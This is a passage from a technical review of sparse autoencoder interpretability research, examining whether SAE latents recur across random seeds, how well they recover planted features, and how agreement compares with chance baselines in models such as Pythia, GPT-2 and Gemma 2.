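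Real text has a few common features and many rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues planted ten clusters of 80 features and made the most common cluster ten times as frequent as the rarest. An SAE with 80 latents divided them among the clusters even more unequally. The researchers' fitted formula assigns about 36 latents to the most common cluster and fewer than two to the rarest. The SAE also recovered the common clusters better.

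A larger test had 400,000 planted features and 1,000 latents. Latents that fired more often had closer matches in other runs, so a true feature may fail to recur because it is rare. But this test can't show whether latents that recur across runs are more likely to match planted features, because with 400,000 features in 20 dimensions, even a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one of them.

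Song and colleagues conclude that agreement is a good proxy for recovery and, in practice, a lower bound on it. In their mismatched tests, agreement was always below recovery, as expected if different runs made mostly unrelated errors. But little in their data would lead different runs to the same error, because the planted strengths are independent and have random signs, so no particular mixture of features is favoured. Correlated features with positive strengths are a harder test.

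### Real structure that rarely recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty were random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features chosen at random, each with a strength of 1. They used several seeds to train TopK SAEs with k = 8 on these activations.

Latents for the ordinary features recurred in almost every run and matched the planted directions almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly. The same difference appeared with other values of k and with shared subspaces of other dimensions.

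These 20 features are hard to identify because they violate the spark condition, as do the three directions in a plane in the theory section. An activation that contains two of the features can usually be written as a sum of two others, so the data constrain the plane much more tightly than the directions within it.

In this experiment, the latents that failed to recur still reflected something real, so failure to recur does not prove that a latent is purely an artifact of the seed. But most of these latents didn't point along a planted direction, so the SAEs had not found 20 true features that then failed to recur. A researcher who interpreted one of the misaligned latents as a single feature would have been misled, and its low recurrence was a correct warning.

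It is less clear how well the SAEs recovered the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the latents matched to these features occupied fewer dimensions than the others, and that the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more similar than expected by chance. This is weaker than full recovery. In a plane, two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25% of the time. If each run had placed 20 latents in the plane at random angles, nearly every latent would have had a match above that threshold in the next run. The observed recurrence was only 25%, which suggests that many of these latents pointed partly out of the plane.

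The planted directions were still present in the data. To show this, Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired. They took the reconstruction error and added back that latent's contribution:

```
activation − reconstruction + contribution of the unstable latent
    ≈ one planted direction in the plane
```

If the SAE has identified the ordinary features correctly, they cancel, and what remains is close to a single planted feature. This reduces the problem to the easy case of k = 1. Clustering the remainders gave directions that matched the 20 planted features substantially better than the original latents did.

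The method isn't practical for language models because it requires knowing how many features share the plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the improved directions in the decoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction, the usual standard for judging an SAE, did not improve. Minimizing the SAE's loss therefore did little to move the decoder toward the more accurate directions.

### Wrong features from the wrong sparsity

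An SAE may also learn a wrong feature because its settings favor it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when L0, the average number of latents active per input, is set too low. Most of their experiments use BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs and its average need not be a whole number.

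Their smallest test has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and when the correlation was zero, there was no mixing.

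The reason is that a latent can partly make up for another latent that isn't allowed to fire. Suppose features i and j are both active with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but only latent i can fire. Let its direction be feature i plus ε parts of feature j, rescaled to length 1, and let the encoder use the same direction. The squared errors are:

```
both features active:     (mᵢ ε − mⱼ)² / (1 + ε²)
only feature i active:    mᵢ² ε² / (1 + ε²)
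```

With mᵢ = 1.2 and mⱼ = 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 lowers the error on joint inputs from 1 to about 0.77 and raises the error on inputs with feature i alone from 0 to only 0.014. For small ε, the decrease is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so some mixing always lowers the overall error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Absorption, described in the previous section, also leads training away from the correct dictionary.

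Their theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. It covers SAEs without offsets and predicts a positive mixture for any two features that compete for a latent, even if they are uncorrelated. The SAEs in the experiments had a decoder offset, which is probably why they behaved differently. The offset can supply the average amount of the missing feature, so the latent only has to model how that amount varies with its own activation. The sign of the mixture then follows the sign of the correlation.

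A larger test had 50 correlated features with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE was trained at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were correct.

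Having too few latents causes similar mixing, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. When they trained SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features, the best L0 was close to 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained components of rarer features that had no latent of their own.

Neither experiment measured whether the mixed latents agreed across seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs from five seeds, but they used them to test a different statistic, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents in the same dictionary. This average was lowest near the true L0 and higher elsewhere, because latents become more alike when they share a component of the same feature.

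Seeds should agree because they all share the same data, and the correlations in that data determine which features mix and with which sign. If all runs added the same amount of feature 0 to a latent, their errors would be identical, and c in the formula above would be 1. As with absorption, the usual threshold would miss the problem, because a latent with 0.3 parts of feature 0 has a cosine of 0.96 with its planted direction.

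Other results suggest some disagreement between seeds. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, the SAE kept many wrong latents, which suggests that it was stuck in a local minimum. If there are many such minima, different seeds may reach different ones. Song and colleagues report that setting k too high or too low reduces both agreement and recovery. But their feature strengths have random signs, so the product mᵢmⱼ averages zero and the pressure toward a common mixture disappears. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens with positive, correlated features.

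This matters in practice because researchers usually keep L0 fixed when they change the seed. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs they surveyed use less than 100. Their estimate is uncertain because the statistic behind it is nearly flat over a wide range in some layers. If it is roughly right, many SAEs have an L0 low enough to produce mixtures, and changing L0 would test their latents better than changing the seed.

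### Most features missed despite fair reconstruction

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a much more crowded dictionary, with 3,200 random directions planted in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. All features were independent and had positive strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE learns its own activation threshold. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller nested dictionaries that must also reconstruct the data. In one test, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

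| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs had an explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reconstructs) of about 0.71. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK's was about 0.67, yet only 3 of the 3,200 planted features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

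The test with equal frequencies is hard but fair, since TopK solved it. Interference between features helps explain why BatchTopK failed here but succeeded in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test. Their test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, whereas this one has 32 times as many features as dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, where TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights also scored close to fully trained ones.

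The test with unequal frequencies is harder than its percentages suggest. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. If recovery had strictly followed frequency, TopK would have found nearly every feature active on more than about one input in 1,100. Those features account for about 99% of all feature activations, and the most common 8% account for about 55%. Korznikov and colleagues don't report the number of training samples, so it is unclear how often the rarest features appeared.

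An explained variance of 0.71 is also weak for noiseless data, where the correct dictionary and codes would give 1. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data moderately well while recovering the planted features very poorly, but it doesn't test SAEs with nearly perfect reconstruction.

Treating features as independent is another simplification, though it should make recovery easier. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations. TopK again did best. With k = 20, its explained variance was 0.90 and its MMCS with the planted features was 0.64. BatchTopK with k = 100 explained almost as much variance (0.89), but its MMCS was only 0.49.

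Korznikov and colleagues report no agreement between seeds for either test, so the wrong latents could be seed noise or systematic artifacts.

### Recurrence against truth

The table below sorts the planted-feature experiments by whether the features recurred and whether they were correct. The entry for recurring but wrong features is a prediction, not a measurement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test with 50 features could provide the measurement with little compute. One would train SAEs with an L0 of 5 from several random starts, then compare how well the runs agree with each other to how well they recover the planted features. If agreement were clearly higher, the runs would be making the same errors.

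| | True | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Song and colleagues: TopK latents when size and k match the data. Gerasimov and colleagues: the 80 ordinary features | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso: mixed latents when L0 is too low. They are wrong and likely to recur, but agreement was not measured |
| Rarely recurs | Gerasimov and colleagues: the 20 planted features in a shared plane, though most of the latents matched to them pointed in wrong directions | Song and colleagues: latents of the standard SAEs, with recovery and agreement both near chance |

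## How often features recur in language models

Researchers who change the SAE seed on a real language model can measure agreement but not recovery. Their best-known figures seem to conflict, since one study found that only 30% of latents recur and another reported an agreement score of about 0.80. In the most detailed study, which used 96 SAEs, about half the latents reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The recurring latents also accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, which is the best evidence so far that recurrence tracks something important.

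### 30% shared, or 0.80 agreement

Paulo and Belrose got the 30% figure from TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. On Pythia 160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them across two seeds. Both figures come from their strict test, which compares encoder as well as decoder directions.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that keeps falling toward zero.

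Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description correctly identified which texts activated it about 87% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that most readers would call features, although latents shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average.

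Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and scored them by PW-MCC, the mean cosine under the best one-to-one matching. They tried several sparsity settings for each design on Pythia and kept the one with the highest score. Five of the designs scored as follows (a gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly):

| SAE design | PW-MCC on Pythia 160M | PW-MCC on Gemma 2 2B |
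|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matched latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.7. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, 83% of pairs had cosines above 0.58.

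### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap arises because 42% is a fraction of latents and 0.82 is a mean cosine. In Paulo and Belrose's first pair of SAEs, latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. The agreeing group must include at least the 42% that were shared, so the mean over the whole dictionary was between 0.49 and 0.72. The mean could therefore have been well above 0.5 with only 42% of latents shared, but it could not have reached 0.82.

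Differences between the SAEs probably account for the rest. Song and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia 160M was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and their chosen k of 20 was the smallest they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionary size or k grows. Song and colleagues also used activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single feedforward block. Choosing the setting with the highest PW-MCC also raises the score. Training length should have had the opposite effect, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training raises overlap.

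Dictionary size affects recurrence less regularly than Paulo and Belrose suggest when they write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents in nine combinations of model and layer. The share of unstable latents, those that reappear in at most 5% of the other runs, rose with dictionary size in five combinations and fell in four. It rose from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but fell from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2.

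The studies also disagree about which design gives the most agreement between seeds. Song and colleagues rank TopK first and L1 last, whereas Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found more agreement between seeds with L1. Paulo and Belrose got the 30% figure from TopK, but Song and colleagues attribute it to standard SAEs, which makes TopK look like the remedy.

Dead latents are a likely reason for the reversal. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and a latent that never fires tends to keep a decoder direction near its random starting point, so it has no close match in another run. Song and colleagues found many matched pairs with a cosine near zero in their standard SAEs, which they attribute to dead latents. The low average is therefore weak evidence about the latents that do fire.

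Within a dictionary, common latents usually match across seeds better than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, latents that fired on more than 2.7% of tokens had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, compared with 0.51 for those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens. The pattern was less clear in Paulo and Belrose's results, where the rarest latents had no partners but many other unmatched latents fired more often than the matched ones.

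### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

A single score for a dictionary can't show which latents recur, so Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each latent's reappearance probability, the share of the other runs in which it has a match. They used their 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, which they had trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 with a billion tokens per run.

The average probability that a latent reappeared in another run was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between and must have averaged roughly 0.6, so the latents don't divide cleanly into stable and unstable.

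To test whether the difference matters, Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents by setting their activations to zero before decoding. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so masking equal numbers would remove more activity from the stable group. The researchers therefore masked four unstable latents for every stable one. At those average rates, the masked unstable latents would fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable ones, so the comparison favors the unstable group.

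Masking unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly, and GPT-2 predicted the next token only slightly worse when the masked reconstruction replaced its real activations. Masking far fewer stable latents did substantially more damage on both measures. The tests were repeated with ten random selections of latents. Another version rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length, to control for the effect of shorter vectors.

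Stable latents account for most of what the SAE reconstructs and most of what GPT-2 uses from the reconstruction to predict text. This is hard to explain if recurring latents are mostly directions that do little but that training happens to produce in every run, as the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's SAE probably were. Recurrence is therefore a useful guide to which latents matter, at least on average and in this setting.

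The masking test gives strong evidence against idle latents and seed noise, but it is a weaker guide to which latents are correct, because a useful mixture of two features would pass it. In the earlier example of French articles, a latent for the merged direction would reconstruct real activations, so masking it would harm both reconstruction and prediction.

More training doesn't remove the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but at a slowing rate. The researchers found both stable and unstable latents in every trained model and layer they tested, but the stable group collapsed in an untrained GPT-2.

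### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and counted words in the more accurate descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words that start with "Tor", "Tro" or "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "so as to" and "no longer". After reading 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

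Spelling patterns can still be true features, since a language model needs them to finish a partly written word. Perhaps an SAE can divide thousands of word fragments among a limited number of latents in many equally good ways, and each run arrives at a different one.

The geometry of the decoder directions supports this idea. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents in one SAE by their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well in another SAE. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also captured the unstable sets of other runs well. So the unstable latents seem to occupy the same region of activation space across seeds, even though their individual directions differ, as with the planted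 features that shared a plane.

But this region has far more dimensions than a plane. An effective rank of 59% corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap heavily in a 768-dimensional space. The overlap is evidence that unstable latents favour some directions over others, but not that they fill a small, well-defined subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

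### Raising agreement by design

Researchers can make SAEs agree more by changing how they train them. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
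| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

The L1 design has the highest agreement across seeds but the worst reconstruction. Its runs could agree because they recover the true features better, since an L1 penalty can single out those features when many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. They could also agree because they share an error, since the penalty rewards absorption in every run. The lower explained variance doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the penalty shrinks all activations, which worsens reconstruction even if every direction is right.

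The two TopK rows raise a similar problem. Lowering k from 64 to 32 nearly halved the unstable share, and Gerasimov and colleagues suggest this is because a tighter constraint leaves the SAE fewer choices. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with planted features showed that latents mix correlated features when k is too small. Those correlations are the same in every run, so the mixtures probably recur too. If they do, using PW-MCC to choose k, as Song and colleagues recommend, could select a dictionary that makes the same errors in every run.

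Penalizing the SAE's weights also raises agreement across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M. Among latents still alive after training, the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, the number alive fell from 16,384 to about 1,700, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than in the percentage shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size. They haven't yet tested this directly by comparing the penalized SAE with an unpenalized one of about 1,700 latents.

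Experiments on images of handwritten digits show how much the matching rule matters. They combined tied initialization, which starts each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions, with decoder directions of length 1. With no weight penalty, this combination raised the share of latents with a decoder match above 0.7 from 4% to 48%. Under the strict test, the share of latents that matched rose only from zero to 1.7%.

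Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from cluster centres in the data, are a clearer case of a shared constraint. Brzozowski and Chung traced much of the agreement reported for these SAEs to identical starting points. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

#### Putting latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct its input from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on up to the full dictionary. This forces the early latents to capture the most useful patterns. Matryoshka SAEs do something similar with a few large groups of latents.

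Wang and colleagues present a theorem that this loss has the true dictionary as its only optimum if the features satisfy the spark condition and are numbered from most to least common. The theorem fails as stated. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.8 and always appear alone with a strength of 1, one on 60% of inputs and the other on 40%. The SAE may use one latent per input, and the loss gives equal weight to reconstruction from the first latent alone and from the full dictionary:

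| Dictionary | Error with first latent only | Error with both latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two true features | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| first latent halfway between them, used for every input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The true dictionary isn't optimal because the compromise has a lower loss. The proof assumes that minimizing the combined loss also minimizes the full dictionary's error, which is false here. Ordering can therefore create its own systematic artifact.

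In practice, ordering helped in one planted experiment. Wang and colleagues planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and very unequal frequencies, and trained each design from ten seeds:

| SAE design | Recovery | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.66 |

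Ordering raised recovery even more than it raised agreement, so the extra agreement in this experiment reflects better features. In a second experiment, with 32 planted features in 16 dimensions, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka designs recovered the features about equally well when feature frequencies were nearly equal.

In each of the other three rows of the table, the runs agreed with one another more than with the planted dictionary. If their errors had been unrelated, agreement would have been at or below recovery, so the runs must have shared some errors. For example, they may have used several latents for the same common features and missed the same rare ones. These averages are evidence that some latents are both recurrent and wrong, which was only a prediction in the previous section.

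On Gemma 2 2B, ordering had mixed effects compared with Matryoshka SAEs. The earliest latents agreed more, but the later ones and the dictionary as a whole agreed less.

#### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues raised agreement without adding a constraint to the loss. They pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that had reappeared most often. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE that started from the least reproducible directions did worse than one that started from random weights.

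Agreement between SAEs built this way can no longer serve as a test, because the researchers selected the directions for agreement. The experiment does show that recurring directions are enough for good reconstruction. But further training moved some latents toward directions that recur less often, so those directions may still be useful.

### Dense latents

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, recur across differently trained SAEs. Some researchers have suspected that they are artifacts, because SAEs are trained to be sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared the densest latents of several differently trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. The top two were always one that fires more as the text goes on and one that fires less. A latent for the first token and one for repetition also reappeared.

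Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* whether SAE training creates dense latents regardless of the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still formed.

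When Nanda blocked the direction that the ultra-rare latents had gathered around, they gathered around another. But dense latents didn't come back elsewhere, which is good evidence that they depend on something particular in the activations.

Some of the structure of dense latents nevertheless comes from the SAE. Most dense latents belong to pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Dorrell derives these pairs from the SAE's objective, whereas *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had conjectured that they were a failure of optimization. An ordinary SAE can't use negative activations, so its best code for a variable that is often positive and often negative has one latent for each sign. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. A count of recurring latents in ordinary SAEs would therefore include such a variable twice.

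Sun and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses some of these directions. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. Removing the direction of one latent in layer 25 lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The effect was much larger than for randomly chosen latents. It shrank when they froze the scaling of the final activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control how confident its predictions are. But they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features.

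They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the true variables in it. An SAE can mix variables that are nearly always active together without reconstructing them worse. The subspace would then recur across seeds while the individual latents changed. Removing the subspace can't test this, but other evidence suggests that many individual dense latents recur too. The same few dense latents kept appearing in GPT-2, and the most frequent latents in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia closely matched their partners.

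### When the training data change

Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same tokens in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but no number of seeds can then expose a latent that depends on a quirk of the sample. A latent that fires once in a million tokens fires only about 1,000 times in a billion, and a few repeated documents could account for many of those firings. Such a latent could recur in all 96 SAEs but disappear from SAEs trained on a new sample of text.

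Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia 70M using text from two large general collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement between SAEs trained on different collections was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between SAEs trained on the same one. Artifacts don't account for all of this drop, because the collections contain different amounts of each kind of text and so give SAEs different features to learn. Wang and colleagues also trained the SAEs on only 50 million tokens, a small fraction of what the other studies used.

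Another approach is to train the SAE on text that the model itself generates. Gerasimov and colleagues cite one such method, FaithfulSAE, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2025. Cho and colleagues argue that collected text can be partly unfamiliar to the model, and they report better agreement across seeds when they use generated text instead. The SAE may be capturing the model's features more faithfully, but less varied text could also raise agreement by giving every run fewer features to learn.

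Keeping the seed fixed while changing the data can inflate agreement. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on the two collections from the same starting weights, agreement rose to 0.8 and the latents kept almost exactly the same order, probably because the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, also started from a single seed. Latents in two of those SAEs may therefore be similar partly because of the shared seed.

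## Chance baselines and untrained networks

Two dictionaries of random directions agree a little, because the matching rule picks the best of thousands of candidates for each latent. A null baseline, the score a method gives when there is nothing to find, measures this effect. In language models of ordinary width, chance explains almost none of the agreement between seeds. An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat. SAEs trained on its activations reconstruct them well and have latents that are easy to describe, but in the one direct test, few of those latents recurred across seeds. Recurrence therefore seems to detect something that the usual quality scores miss.

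### The best match among random directions

In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The directions within a given angle of the fixed vector form a spherical cap, and a standard inequality limits the share of the sphere that the cap covers. For m random candidates, this gives:

```
chance that one candidate has cosine ≥ t:       at most exp(−d t²/2)
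expected number of candidates with cosine ≥ t:  at most m exp(−d t²/2)
the second bound equals 1 when                  t = √(2 ln m / d)
```

The best match therefore has a cosine near √(2 ln m / d). For m = 16,384 latents in d = 768 dimensions, that is 0.16. This estimate is slightly high because it uses an upper bound on the share of the sphere with cosine above t. The exact share is ½ I(1 − t²; (d − 1)/2, ½), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, and using it gives a median best match of 0.14.

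Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia 160M were this size, so their scores of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for standard SAEs are both far above chance. The probability that a latent has a match in a random dictionary at the usual threshold of 0.7 is below 10⁻⁷⁷. The baseline also helps interpret low averages. If half the latents in a dictionary were dead and still pointed in random directions, an overall score of 0.47 would mean that the other half averaged about 0.80.

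Chance agreement rises when the directions crowd into few dimensions. Decoder directions tend to lie where the activations vary, so the relevant d can be much smaller than the width of the layer. For 16,384 random directions:

| Dimensions occupied | √(2 ln m / d) | Median best match, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

In about 24 dimensions or fewer, most latents in a random dictionary of this size would pass the 0.7 threshold by chance. Such matches are a risk for a model like Evo1, in which four directions hold 99% of the variance. They matter little for GPT-2, where even the unstable latents spread over about 450 dimensions and the chance level is about 0.19.

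Activations rarely vary equally along all the directions they occupy. If their variances along the principal components are λ₁ to λ_d, random vectors with the same variances have a typical cosine of about 1/√d_eff, where

```
d_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)
```

Using d_eff in place of d gives a rough chance level. A large mean activation raises the chance level further, as it did for the cluster centres from Pythia 160M. A researcher can avoid these approximations by drawing random dictionaries with the same mean and covariance as the activations, then running the whole matching procedure on them.

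A chance baseline is too easy to beat if it leaves out the search for the best match. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 between seeds, against 0.034 for a random baseline. But the baseline draws its candidates at random, while the real comparison selects them by decoder similarity. The SAEs have 1,280 latents. In a 50-dimensional space, for example, the best of 1,280 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.44 with a given direction. The agreement between seeds may well be real, but the 21-to-1 ratio between the two cosines overstates the evidence for it.

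### Reconstruction settles before agreement does

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked reconstruction and agreement during training on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Liu calculated the chance level of MMCS from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The result was within 0.03% of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

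Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when agreement between seeds was still indistinguishable from chance. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level of 0.30.

Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. A large SAE can apparently reconstruct well by combining nearly random directions. Researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off may therefore find low recurrence only because they stopped too early.

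Ratios to chance are hard to compare between models because the highest possible ratio depends on the chance level. On layer 21 of Pythia 410M, Liu found agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training, with dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank. The ratio for the arithmetic model was 2.44, but even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 there. For 1,000 to 10,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, chance is about 0.10 to 0.12, so the raw agreement on Pythia was probably between 0.4 and 0.6, lower than on the arithmetic model. A fairer scale is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. It gives 0.61 for the arithmetic model and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for Pythia.

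Liu also reports that when dead latents were resampled, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of the baseline. Liu calls this a "phantom consistency artifact" of training dynamics. Comparison with a random dictionary wouldn't have exposed it, since 0.888 is about three times chance. Liu found it by measuring agreement repeatedly during training.

Resampling may have led different runs to copy the same inputs. If Liu's SAEs restarted dead latents as copies of badly reconstructed inputs, as Bricken and colleagues' did, the runs probably reconstructed many of the same inputs badly early in training, and they had only 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 to copy. Their dictionaries would then have shared many copies until training moved them apart. Copies of different inputs may also have looked alike because the activations had a large average component. Letting each run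 resample from a separate half of the inputs would test the first conjecture, and subtracting the average activation would test the second.

### Matching directions, different activations

Two latents with matching decoder directions can fire on different inputs, because their encoders may differ. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes training with limited compute that looked finished judging by reconstruction, although decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and in functional tests lagged. The paper recommends reporting decoder agreement relative to chance, along with reconstruction, activation agreement on new data, and checks against planted features or the model's behaviour.

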